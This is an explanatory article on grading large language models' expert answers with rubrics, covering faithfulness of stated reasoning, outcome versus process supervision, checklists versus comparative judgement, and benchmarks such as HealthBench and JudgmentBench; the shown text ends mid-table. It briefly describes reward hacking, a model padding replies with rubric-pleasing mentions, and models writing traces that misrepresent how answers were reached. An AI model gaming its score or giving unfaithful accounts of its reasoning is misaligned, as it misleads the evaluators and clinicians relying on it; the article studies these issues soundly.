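# Grading AI answers by rubric for expert reasoning, and evaluating the process behind them

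## What is being graded: the answer, the reasoning it shows and the process behind it

A rubric is a list of stated criteria, usually weighted, for scoring a piece of work. Teachers have marked essays with rubrics for decades. AI developers now use them to score the open-ended answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in fields such as medicine and law. A good answer in these fields may run to several paragraphs, and two good answers may look quite different. Another model often does the marking. Some criteria concern facts, and others concern reasoning, such as whether the answer weighs the alternatives a specialist would weigh or ties its advice to the evidence in the case.

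Some people take a high mark on those reasoning criteria to mean that the answer contains good reasoning, while others take it to mean that the model reasoned well to reach the answer. The second claim is much harder to support.

### One answer, four things to assess

In an invented case, a doctor tells a model that a 58-year-old man has sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back, and that his blood pressure is 30 points lower in the left arm than in the right. The model replies that the most urgent possibility is aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. It cites the sudden onset and the difference in blood pressure as evidence, and recommends ordering a CT angiogram at once and holding off on blood thinners until someone has read the scan.

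In this example, the conclusion is the diagnosis and the plan. The expressed reasoning is the argument written in the reply, which covers the onset, the gap between the arms, and what they suggest. Both are part of the final output, which is the answer the user receives, including any explanation.

Before replying, the model may have written a page of intermediate text, naming a heart attack as the likely diagnosis and then revising it after looking up a guideline with a search tool. This text, together with the tool calls and their results, is called the trace. Some products show it to the user, while others summarise or hide it.

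The underlying process is the computation that produced the answer. In a language model, this is a very long series of arithmetic operations on numbers that represent text, and neither the reply nor the trace necessarily describes it correctly. For example, the model may have named dissection just because medical texts so often pair it with the words "tearing" and "chest pain". It would then have given the same answer even if the readings from both arms had been the same. Its sentence about the arms would be medically sound but would not accurately describe how it reached the answer. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what determined its answer.

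The grader is the person or model that applies the rubric. In output-only grading, the grader sees only the final output, which includes the conclusion and the expressed reasoning. Process evaluation means judging how the model produced the answer, which evaluators can do in two quite different ways. They can grade the trace, which still means reading text that the model wrote, or they can experiment on the model, for example by making the two blood pressures equal and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

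A small rubric for the chest-pain reply might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Names aortic dissection as the most urgent possibility | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends an immediate CT angiogram | 1.0 | Yes |
| Cites the blood pressure difference as evidence | 0.7 | Yes |
| Avoids advising blood thinners before the scan | 0.9 | Yes |
| Advises alerting a surgical team | 0.3 | No |

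Each line is a criterion, which the grader judges met or not met; some rubrics use a short scale instead. Four of these are presence criteria, which give credit when the answer contains something. The line about blood thinners is an absence criterion: it gives credit when the answer avoids a fault, and in some rubrics such a criterion takes points away when the answer commits one. The weights are those that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, assigned to criteria labelled essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfall (0.9). Their formula adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the sum of all the weights:

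$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. The reply scores 3.6 out of 3.9, or 0.92. Delete the sentence about the arms and the score falls to 2.9 out of 3.9, or 0.74. Now keep the sentence, and suppose instead that the blood pressures played no part in the computation. The score stays at 0.92, because nothing that the grader reads has changed.

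Testing specialists would describe this in terms of reliability and validity. A score is reliable if repeated gradings agree, and ten physicians could easily agree on every line of the table. A score is valid if it measures what people take it to measure, so its validity depends on what someone wants to claim from it. The 0.92 might be a valid measure of the reply but not of how the model arrived at it.

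Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, build this limit into their definitions. They grade what they call expressed clinical reasoning, meaning the use of information, the justification and the proposed decisions that a reader can observe in a response to a specified case. A score, on their account, is a judgement about that response under those conditions. They do not treat it as direct evidence of the model's internal process, or of general clinical competence or benefit to patients. (Their rubric is a proposal, and they have not yet tested whether raters using it agree.)

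In comparative judgement, the grader chooses the better of two answers instead of scoring each against criteria. In reward hacking, a model that developers train on a score may learn to raise the score without improving at what it was meant to measure. For example, a model trained on the table above might learn to mention blood pressure in every reply about chest pain, even when it isn't relevant to the case.

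### From marked essays to prompt-specific rubrics

Examiners turned to stated criteria because judges disagreed so much without them. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), a large number of judges graded the same student papers, and more than half of the variability in the grades was random or came from individual readers' idiosyncratic preferences. This was a problem for mass testing. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964) reports that about 80,000 candidates wrote a 20-minute essay for the College Board, the American admissions-testing body, and that 145 readers marked the essays within a week. The reported mark was the sum of two readings, which reduces the effect of one reader's preferences but doesn't remove it.

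Medicine had the same trouble with its oral and bedside examinations. *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* recounts that John Stokes published a critique of the clinical examination in 1974 and recommended, among other things, a checklist "to improve reliability". According to *Student evaluation of an OSCE in paediatrics*, Harden introduced the objective structured clinical examination in 1975. It assesses each part of a student's clinical competence in a set and consistent way.

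Later instruments scored reasoning directly. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) traces the line of tools that leads most directly to AI evaluation back to IDEA, a 2015 tool for scoring the reasoning that trainee doctors write in patients' notes. IDEA covers the summary of the case, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation and the alternatives. Agreement between raters was moderate, at 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a revised version reached 0.84, so redesign can make scoring much more reliable. Validity is a separate problem, because these tools generally assume that what someone writes or says is a meaningful account of their reasoning. The Assessment of Reasoning Tool, for example, includes items on how speakers monitor their own thinking, which work only if speakers describe their doubts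 sincerely. Jiang and colleagues argue that the assumption was already questionable for human authors and is much more so for a language model.

AI developers, by contrast, turned to rubrics after relying on tests that a program could mark, chiefly multiple-choice exams. In training, they used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code and rewards the model if it passes. Most expert work can't be checked this way. No program can confirm that a discharge plan is right, and several plans may be defensible. Exam marks are a weak substitute for such a check. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alaa and colleagues in which correctness on exam questions only weakly predicted correctness on real clinical cases, and the ranking of models could reverse between the two.

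The usual workaround was comparative judgement, in which developers collected people's choices between pairs of answers and trained a reward model, a model that scores answers, to predict them. Such models need many comparisons and tend to favour superficial features like length and formatting, as Gunjal and colleagues point out. Their alternative was to have a language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for every prompt, working from a reference answer. The rubric has to be specific to the prompt because a general criterion such as "the response is concise" doesn't test what a particular case requires. They also show that checking answers with a program is a special case of their method, equivalent to using a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. Human experts wrote prompt-specific criteria too, most prominently the physicians behind HealthBench, a 2025 collection of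 5,000 medical conversations.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of this work, defines a rubric by four properties. Its criteria are explicit (written in natural language), structured (related to one another in a stated way), decomposable (split into independent units) and verifiable (open to independent, repeatable checking). The survey presents the history of the field as a steady deepening, from overall impressions, through explicit criteria and rubrics used as training rewards, to rubrics that models generate for themselves. These periods overlap a good deal, though, and the survey's classification is more useful than its chronology.

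That classification sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no propositions, as the chest-pain table does. It also separates output-level rubrics, which apply to the final response, from process-level rubrics, which apply to intermediate reasoning steps or actions. Process-level rubrics exist because a model can reach a correct answer by a flawed route, which Chen and colleagues call spurious reasoning. They point out that output-level rewards don't measure how the model produced its answer.

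A process-level rubric in this sense grades the trace, meaning the steps that the model has written down or the actions that the system has logged. The trace provides more information than the final output alone, but it doesn't show the underlying process, and a model can write a misleading trace just as it can write a misleading explanation.

### Outcome and process supervision

The distinction between these levels goes back to a debate about training models to do arithmetic. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared two kinds of supervision, the feedback from which a model learns: feedback on the final result and feedback on each step. They describe their study as the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a natural language task. They used grade-school word problems whose answers are whole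 numbers, so a program could check the answers but people had to check the steps.

The study measured two kinds of error separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems that a model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which the written solution contains at least one wrong step. A model trained only on whether its answers were right had a final-answer error of 23.5%, close to the 22.3% of a model trained to imitate solutions written by people, but its trace error was higher, at 19.8% against 11.4%. The trace-error figures are noisy. Depending on whether one rater or both had to flag a mistake, the first ranges from 7.9% to 31.7% and the second from 4.8% to 18.0%. The gap persisted when a reward model picked the best of many attempts (12.4% against 4.4%).

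In one example, the model was asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. A grader who looked only at the number would give full marks, because the answer is right despite the false statement in the reasoning.

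Another of their findings, however, suggests that feedback on outcomes can teach a reward model to recognise good steps. The team trained a model only on whether final answers were correct, and its predictions agreed with human judgements of the individual steps more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer, and they warn that mathematics may be unusual because wrong steps there seldom lead to the right result. The finding supports inferring the quality of the process from the outcome, but only to the extent that bad reasoning rarely produces right answers. The argument looks weaker for a diagnosis, where a model choosing among a handful of common conditions can be right for a bad reason fairly often.

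In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI researchers then repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics questions. The researchers trained a process reward model on those labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. When the model chose from a large pool of solutions to each problem, the highest-scoring solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On recent science and mathematics examinations, the same method solved 72.9% of problems, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes.

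The two large reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical data, and process supervision did better there too. They think the earlier near-tie on final answers reflects the small amount of step feedback available in 2022. They also note that automatic answer-checking marks a solution as correct when wrong reasoning happens to reach the right answer.

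The two teams valued step-by-step feedback for partly different reasons, and someone may accept either reason without the other. The OpenAI team scored final answers, so its results show that checking steps is a good way to get more answers right. The DeepMind team was also worried about bad steps behind correct answers, which matter to a student learning the method.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind recommend outcome feedback, which doesn't check the steps, where a reliable and complete measure of success exists. For example, engineers can measure the power consumption and area of a chip layout without knowing how to design one, whereas grading the design process would take detailed expert knowledge. The argument for grading only the output of expert answers is similar. A doctor reads and acts on the reply, so a dangerous dose in it is dangerous however the model came to write it.

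In both of these experiments "process" meant written steps. The model's answer was its worked solution, so the final output and the trace were the same text, whereas many current systems write their intermediate reasoning separately from the reply. Uesato and colleagues cautioned even then that such text need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens inside the network. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also separate the written trace from the hidden state of the solution, and note that a fluent and consistent chain of reasoning can be causally disconnected from the answer that follows it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, note that the same correct solution may come from an abstraction that transfers to new problems, a memorised pattern, a brittle heuristic, or a long search through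 candidates. They add that checking the validity of each step does not show whether the model would revise its view if the evidence changed.

The difference matters in practice to a hospital considering using the model from the chest-pain case. Its next patient may have an ordinary-sounding pain, and the gap in blood pressure between the arms may be the only clue. The score of 0.92 is encouraging for that patient if the blood pressures helped determine the model's first answer, but not if the model relied only on the word "tearing". The grader based the score on the reply, which would read the same in both cases. This raises the question of what anyone can infer about the process from a score on the output.

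## Writing criteria for expert reasoning, and what itemised criteria miss

A score can only reflect the criteria written into the rubric, so any inference about a model's reasoning depends first on those criteria. The rubric for expressed clinical reasoning by Jiang and colleagues, most of them at King's College London, is a useful example because they explain their choices in detail. They released it in September 2026 and revised it in October. Raters use it to judge a model's reply to a clinical case in seven domains, most of which have several parts, scored from 1 to 5.

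| Domain | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| 1. Factual accuracy and groundedness | Whether the medical statements are correct, and whether the record supports the claims about this patient |
| 2. Reasoning process | Whether the written steps are valid, coherent, efficient and complete |
| 3. Diagnostic reasoning | The summary of the problem, the possible diagnoses, the choice of tests and any causal claims |
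| 4. Temporal reasoning | Dates, trends and the order of events |
| 5. Uncertainty | Expressed confidence, revision in light of new evidence, and requests for missing information |
| 6. Clinical safety | Recognising emergencies, avoiding harm, and resisting a user's mistaken suggestions |
| 7. Communication | Clarity, fit to the reader, and following instructions |

Despite its name, the second domain covers only the reasoning written in the reply, so a high score there is not evidence about the model's internal process. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested agreement between raters, the rubric's validity or its usefulness in a clinic, and they expect raters to need training. The rubric shows how a careful author might design criteria, but there is no evidence yet that the design works.

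### General criteria and a key for each case

The seven domains are generic, so the same wording can be reused for a stroke or a rash. But the grader then has to know what good reasoning would look like in each case.

Models seem to be poor at supplying that knowledge themselves, at least in law. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews studies of how people and models grade open-text legal answers. In one, open models graded German criminal-law solutions without a sample solution or rubric, and their grades barely correlated with human graders' grades. In another, giving OpenAI's GPT-5 the sample solution and grading scheme for German exam scripts raised its agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the study used only 87 scripts, and the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human graders.

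General criteria did much better when the grader also had a reference solution. A model scored German case solutions using ten general criteria and a reference solution, and its scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human graders' scores. Nagl attributes this to the task-specific content.

Jiang and colleagues combine general domains with a key for each case, which an author prepares before anyone looks at the replies. The key gives the intended reader, the evidence available at the time of the decision, the acceptable alternatives and the dangerous conditions a reply must not miss. For the man with tearing chest pain, it would probably list both heart attack and aortic dissection, because the two can look alike and blood thinners help with a heart attack but can be disastrous in a dissection.

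For its list of possible diagnoses, a reply scores 1 if it "misses a case-critical diagnosis or dangerous mimic" and 2 if it includes a relevant diagnosis but omits an important alternative. The reply that scored 0.92 on the small rubric in the previous section never mentions a heart attack, so a strict rater could give it a 2 here.

The key also guards against hindsight. If the early evidence favoured a heart attack, a model that ranked it first shouldn't lose marks just because a later scan showed a dissection.

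### One overall mark or many items

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts three ways to use a model as a grader: choosing the better of two answers, rating one answer on a numeric scale, and giving a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion in a list. With the list, the grader doesn't have to decide what separates a 7 out of 10 from an 8, but someone has to decide how to combine the verdicts.

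Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the scores separately and treat a single combined score as optional. For those who want one, they offer three sets of weights. The set for diagnostic tasks gives diagnostic reasoning 30% and clinical safety 10%, while the set for communication and safety gives them 15% and 25%. They present these weights as illustrations and have no data to support them.

Weights may not matter much, and many testing specialists have argued that they don't. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, tested this by rescoring the first 13 stations of a final-year medical examination, each a short task or encounter with a patient or actor that an examiner watches and scores. The designers had given more marks to the items they thought more important. When the researchers made every item worth one mark instead, the result changed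 for eight candidates, or 3% of the cohort. If about a tenth of the candidates were near the pass mark, as the researchers assume, roughly 30% of that group got a different result.

The simplified scheme also removed partial credit, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the weights. Still, weights probably matter little when comparing averages over thousands of answers, but more when deciding whether a particular model clears a threshold.

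A long list of items can also lead raters to penalise a model several times for one mistake. Jiang and colleagues tell raters to record each error once, under the part of the rubric where it mainly belongs, and to lower another score only if the reply shows a separate fault there. For example, a model that never asks for an essential test result loses marks under information seeking, but its summary of the case may still be good given the information it had.

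Nagl describes a similar rule in German examination law, under which examiners may not penalise a candidate again for reasoning that is wrong only because of an earlier decision. Dependencies between answers are awkward to build into a rubric even when the candidate has made no mistake. Suppose question A is worth four points and question B six, and B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who defensibly answers no never reaches B. Marking that script out of ten penalises a legitimate solution, but marking it out of four can give full marks for less work. Nagl's remedy requires the examiner to write a separate path through the rubric, with its own rule for calculating the total.

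### Yes-or-no items or a scale

Nagl says that graders tend to agree more on yes-or-no items than on finer scales, partly because coarse labels discard information. Even then, agreement may be only moderate. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark with expert-written rubrics for professional reasoning, pairs of experts judged whether answers met each criterion. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.589, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

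A yes-or-no item can miss how well a reply handles uncertainty. Suppose the criterion is "acknowledges uncertainty". A reply that ends with "please consult a doctor" arguably meets it, and so does a reply explaining that nobody can rule out a dissection without a scan. On Jiang and colleagues' scale, the first reply scores 2 because it hedges "without engaging with the specific uncertainty". The second scores at least 3, the level for a reply that "identifies that uncertainty exists and names its source". Higher scores require confidence in proportion to the evidence and, where relevant, a next step that would reduce the uncertainty.

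The drawback is that raters must tell a 4 from a 5. Jiang and colleagues describe only levels 1, 3 and 5 in some parts of the rubric, and ask users either to define levels 2 and 4 before scoring or to use three levels. Otherwise each rater would invent their own rule for the undefined levels. Homer and colleagues describe a compromise from medical examinations, in which designers combine related small items into one larger item, such as prescribing, which is scored on three levels.

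### Credit for content and penalties for faults

Presence criteria greatly outnumber absence criteria in the rubrics that developers use for training, which encourages models to mention more things. Jiang and colleagues include several rules to counter this. Under these rules, raters give no credit for naming several ways to get a patient urgent care if the reply doesn't make clear what to do, but they do give credit for a justified decision not to order a test. Extra explanation doesn't lower the score if it clarifies a decision, but repetition that obscures the important points does.

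Serious faults are harder to handle because a weighted average lets good points make up for them. Advising blood thinners before the scan could kill the patient, yet it would have lowered the chest-pain reply's score on the small rubric only from 0.92 to 0.69. Leaving out the sentence about the blood pressures would have lowered it to 0.74, just 0.05 higher.

In a Polish study in Nagl's review, a model grader scored three model-written judgments far too high. The judgments were entered in an examination for the country's public-procurement appeals board. The examining committee failed all three for fundamental errors, scoring them between 8 and 37 out of 100. The model grader, which had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave them 85 to 90.

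Jiang and colleagues flag critical errors separately so that the average score can't hide them. The case writer lists these errors in advance, and a reply that commits one gets a flag that no other score can cancel, as well as a lower safety score. A reply without a flag may still contain dangerous errors that aren't on the list, so the method depends on the case writer foreseeing what could go wrong.

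### Who writes the criteria, and who checks them

Criteria written by experts are expensive. Nagl reports that each item in PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark of legal practice, took about three hours of expert time, including its rubric. Models can write criteria far more cheaply, but Nagl finds that these are generally worse than the ones experts write.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also found an advantage for human-written rubrics, in an experiment that trained copies of a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on different kinds of score. On one set of prompts, the copy trained on human-written rubrics had a win rate of 62.2%. The copy trained on model-written rubrics reached 52.8%, barely above the 51.3% for a copy trained on a grader's overall rating without a rubric. On AlpacaEval, a general test of chat answers, human-written rubrics led model-written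 ones by 46.4% to 39.5%, but correcting for length removed the difference (28.0% against 28.2%). Some of the advantage of human-written criteria may therefore come from longer answers.

Nagl thinks a model may draft a rubric as long as the examiner reviews and adopts it. The draft should show which criteria restate the official solution and which ones the model added, since a solution doesn't determine how much each step is worth or which other methods are acceptable. Nagl wants the rubric fixed before formal grading starts, as do Jiang and colleagues. If graders find a defect later, they should correct it in a new version and regrade every affected answer. Otherwise, a rubric's author could adjust the criteria after seeing which model the criteria favoured.

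### Do checklists recognise experienced doctors?

These choices all assume that a list of items can capture expertise. Medical educators have debated this for decades, because examiners in structured clinical examinations can either tick items on a checklist or give a global rating, which is an overall judgement on a scale.

The best-known evidence against checklists comes from *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999). The study tested 14 clinical clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 residents and 14 family physicians. The experienced doctors got higher global ratings than the trainees but lower checklist scores. A plausible explanation is that an experienced doctor asks only a few well-chosen questions, whereas a student works through the whole list and gets a tick for each one.

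If that is right, the trouble comes partly from checklists that reward thoroughness. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research on checklists that keep only the items that help to distinguish between competing diagnoses. In physical examinations, scores from these shorter lists generalised better than scores from exhaustive ones. For the chest-pain case, such a list would include comparing the blood pressure in the two arms and leave out most of the routine questions.

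The 1999 result may also be less general than the paper's title suggests. In 2019 Wood and Pugh pointed out that the case against checklists rested mainly on a study with two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations at which internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years had received both ratings and checklist scores. The ratings rose with training while the checklist scores did not at only one station. The two rose equally at 13 stations. Homer and colleagues also cite a 2015 systematic review in which Ilgen and colleagues examined 45 studies and concluded that the evidence for checklists was not as weak as people had thought.

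Results still vary. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a 2014 study of about 140 people on an emergency-care course, reports poor reliability for the checklist. Scores on a knowledge test correlated weakly with the global rating (0.27) and not significantly with the checklist (0.14).

Wood and Pugh's evidence is broader than that of Hodges and colleagues, but they compared trainees only with other trainees. Both findings could be right if checklist scores rise throughout training and then fall among practising doctors who have learned to take shortcuts. This matters for AI because developers want to know whether the reasoning in an answer resembles a specialist's, and of the two, only Hodges and colleagues tested experienced practitioners. Their evidence on that point is limited to 14 physicians and two stations.

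### Tacit expertise and comparative judgement

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argues more generally against grading by criteria fixed in advance, because experts recognise good work by features they can't fully list. The quality of complex work depends on how its parts fit together, and a grader may notice something important that nobody thought to list. In a legal brief, this might be the decision to drop a sound but distracting argument.

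Graders often don't work from the written criteria. In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked 12 lecturers at two British universities to think aloud while they graded two assignments. The lecturers judged the work as a whole. Many ignored the criteria, and those who used them did so mostly to check or justify a grade they had already reached. A completed marking sheet may therefore be an unreliable account of how the grader reached the mark, much as a model's explanation may be of how it reached an answer.

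Comparative judgement replaces the list of criteria with many choices between pairs of answers, which a statistical model can turn into a ranking. Its supporters claim that people are better at telling which of two things is greater than at putting a number on either, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927. They also claim that comparing answers lets experts use knowledge they can't put into words.

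It is hard to test whether comparisons are more accurate than rubrics, because each method is in effect its own definition of quality and there is usually no third standard to check them against. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by producing answers at three levels of quality and checking which method ranked them in the right order.

### How JudgmentBench worked

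The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection belonging to the legal AI company Harvey. They included drafting a reply to a summary judgment brief and explaining how a warrant expires. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, and other legal experts had reviewed it. The rubrics awarded points for good features and deducted points for faults such as invented material.

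Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Its instructions named six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance) and set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The researchers generated 50 versions of each answer at each level. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience judged the variation realistic for the work of junior lawyers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the excellent answer over the good one 69% of the time, and the good one over the intermediate one 67% of the time. The researchers chose not to make the levels easier to tell apart because they wanted to avoid trivial comparisons.

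Fifty-one practising attorneys then graded the answers. For each task, an attorney either scored three answers with the rubric or compared the same kind of answers in three pairs, but not both. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

For the rubric, Yang and colleagues averaged the scores at each level. For the comparisons, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level a strength $\theta$ such that

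$$P(\text{level } a \text{ beats level } b) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{e^{\theta_a} + e^{\theta_b}}$$

They then measured how well each method's order matched the intended order, using Spearman's rank correlation. With three levels and no ties, the correlation for a single task can only be 1 (the intended order), 0.5, −0.5 or −1 (the reverse order). The average over the 30 tasks was 0.908 for comparative judgement and 0.150 for the rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes each, against 4.73 minutes for a rubric score.

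The gap looks smaller at the level of single judgements. Attorneys preferred the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons, and it scored higher on the rubrics in 54.2% of pairs, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. Pooling many judgements turned the moderate tendency in the comparisons into a nearly perfect order, but it couldn't do the same for the rubrics because their average scores hardly followed the intended order.

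The scores on individual criteria suggest why. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on the same criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Most criteria concerned things that either all the answers did or none did. When the scores differed, the better answer was only slightly more likely to score higher. An excellent answer got more points than an intermediate one in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

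Deductions were a further problem when GPT-5.4 did the grading, because they put excellent answers slightly behind intermediate ones. Excellent answers earned more positive points on average (10.3 against 9.4) but also lost more (3.0 against 1.9).

### What the attorneys were responding to

The way the researchers made the levels limits what the result can show, because a higher level nearly always meant a longer answer. The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and picking the longer answer in every pair would have been right 99.3% of the time.

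Yang and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up. Twelve of the attorneys returned to judge 300 pairs in which a new version of the weaker answer was longer than the excellent one. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To estimate the part that length played, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer as much as being shorter now hurt it:

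$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Here $L$ is the effect associated with length and $Q$ is everything else. Solving gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$, so about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of that share may be legitimate, since a longer legal analysis can cover more of the issues, and the rewritten answers may also have improved in substance. $Q$'s share of the advantage could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

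Under this model, attorneys would choose the excellent answer 57.0% of the time if the two answers were equally long, which is close to the 54.2% for the rubrics. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, and nobody has corrected the rubrics' figure for length, so they don't establish that attorneys and rubrics perform equally well. But the contrast between 0.908 and 0.150 greatly exaggerates what is known about the attorneys' ability to recognise better legal reasoning.

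The study also gives little support to the argument from tacit expertise, that comparisons work because they draw on knowledge experts can't put into words. If that were so, the most experienced attorneys should have benefited most, but they gained less than those with four to seven years of practice. The less experienced group picked the higher-level answer in 74.3% of comparisons, against 55.5% with the rubric. For attorneys with 20 years or more, the figures were 55.7% and 50.6%. The senior group had only seven attorneys, so this could be chance. It could also mean that senior lawyers don't share the idea of quality built into the prompt. Yang and colleagues think the benefit to less experienced attorneys fits the simpler explanation, that comparing is easier than scoring.

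Nagl also objects that the prompts moved all six qualities up or down together. Real answers tend to be uneven, where one covers an issue that another omits, and rubrics are meant to detect such differences. Yang and colleagues tried answers with mixed profiles and found that comparisons still did better, at 58% against 45%, but GPT-5.4 did the grading in that test and no attorneys took part. Nagl adds that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, so the low score may reflect these rubrics more than rubrics in general.

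### What rubrics offer in exchange

Comparative judgement produces a ranking without reasons. A lawyer can learn from it that one model's memo is better than another's, but not whether either memo is good enough to send or what it lacks. The ranking may also change when new answers are added. Nagl considers the lack of reasons disqualifying for examinations, because German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade. A hospital or law firm choosing a model has a similar need for reasons, even if no one is legally obliged to give them.

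JudgmentBench shows how useful it is to have the reasons for a judgement. When the rubrics performed badly, Yang and colleagues could find the ties and deductions in the existing scores. But to find out how much length had influenced the comparisons, they had to bring attorneys back for 300 new judgements.

Graders can also reuse a rubric for every later model, whereas comparing answers directly requires new comparisons for each one. This helps only if the criteria separate good answers from mediocre ones, and most of the criteria in JudgmentBench did not. Rubric writers can check this before relying on a rubric by grading a few answers of known quality and looking for criteria on which every answer gets the same mark.

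The two methods can also work together. Nagl reviews a study of four American law-school examinations in which a model that compared scripts in pairs, using the professor's rubric, did about as well as one that scored each script against the rubric. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that people use rubrics to guide their comparisons. Researchers can also derive new criteria from comparisons, as in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, where a model writes criteria from pairs of answers. An expert who can't list in advance what makes a good brief may still be able to say why one brief is better than another.

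## Scoring an answer and checking the grader against experts

Scoring an answer with a rubric requires a grader to apply each criterion and a formula to combine the verdicts. The choice of formula can change which of two answers scores higher, and so can a single mistake by the grader.

### The steps of a grading run

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software that grades an answer one criterion at a time. Each request to the grader contains the user's question, the answer and only one criterion, plus a reference answer if the evaluator supplies one. The grader replies "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", and adds a sentence or two citing evidence from the answer. Three graders using a twelve-item rubric would need 36 requests. The software then settles disagreements between graders, for example by majority vote, and calculates the score with ordinary code.

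When a criterion is marked "cannot assess", someone has to decide whether the software should give no credit, give partial credit or leave the criterion out of the calculation. Leaving it out can reward vagueness, because an answer too vague to assess loses no credit on a criterion that a clearer answer might have failed.

The explanations help people find out why a score is low, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that the explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations and don't replace human review.

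Evaluators can also put the whole rubric into one call. The grader may return a verdict on every criterion or just one overall score. These are different tasks, and studies that compare "one call" with "many calls" don't all test the same one.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is the best-known benchmark of this kind. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. Its 5,000 conversations cover many medical specialties and several languages, and the user may be a patient or a clinician. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail. The physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, or about ten per conversation.

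*TheraAgent* (2026) scores a reply by dividing the total points it earns by the maximum it could have earned. Criteria for faults carry negative points, which reduce the total but don't change the maximum.

OpenAI has since released a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, in which physicians wrote the conversations while using ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot for medical staff. The tasks cover advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians reviewed every example over three phases, according to OpenMFM's teaching slides, *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the company's headline result, that GPT-5.4 beat human doctors who had unlimited time and internet access. That result comes from scoring written answers against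 a rubric, so how much weight it deserves depends on the scoring rule and the grader.

### A worked example

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a model which painkiller she can use for a sore back. Ibuprofen and similar drugs make dangerous bleeding more likely in people on warfarin, so any reply that recommends them loses six points under the rubric for this example.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
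|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol as the first choice | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +4 | Yes | No |
| Tells her to check with her warfarin clinic | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests heat and gentle movement | +2 | No | No |
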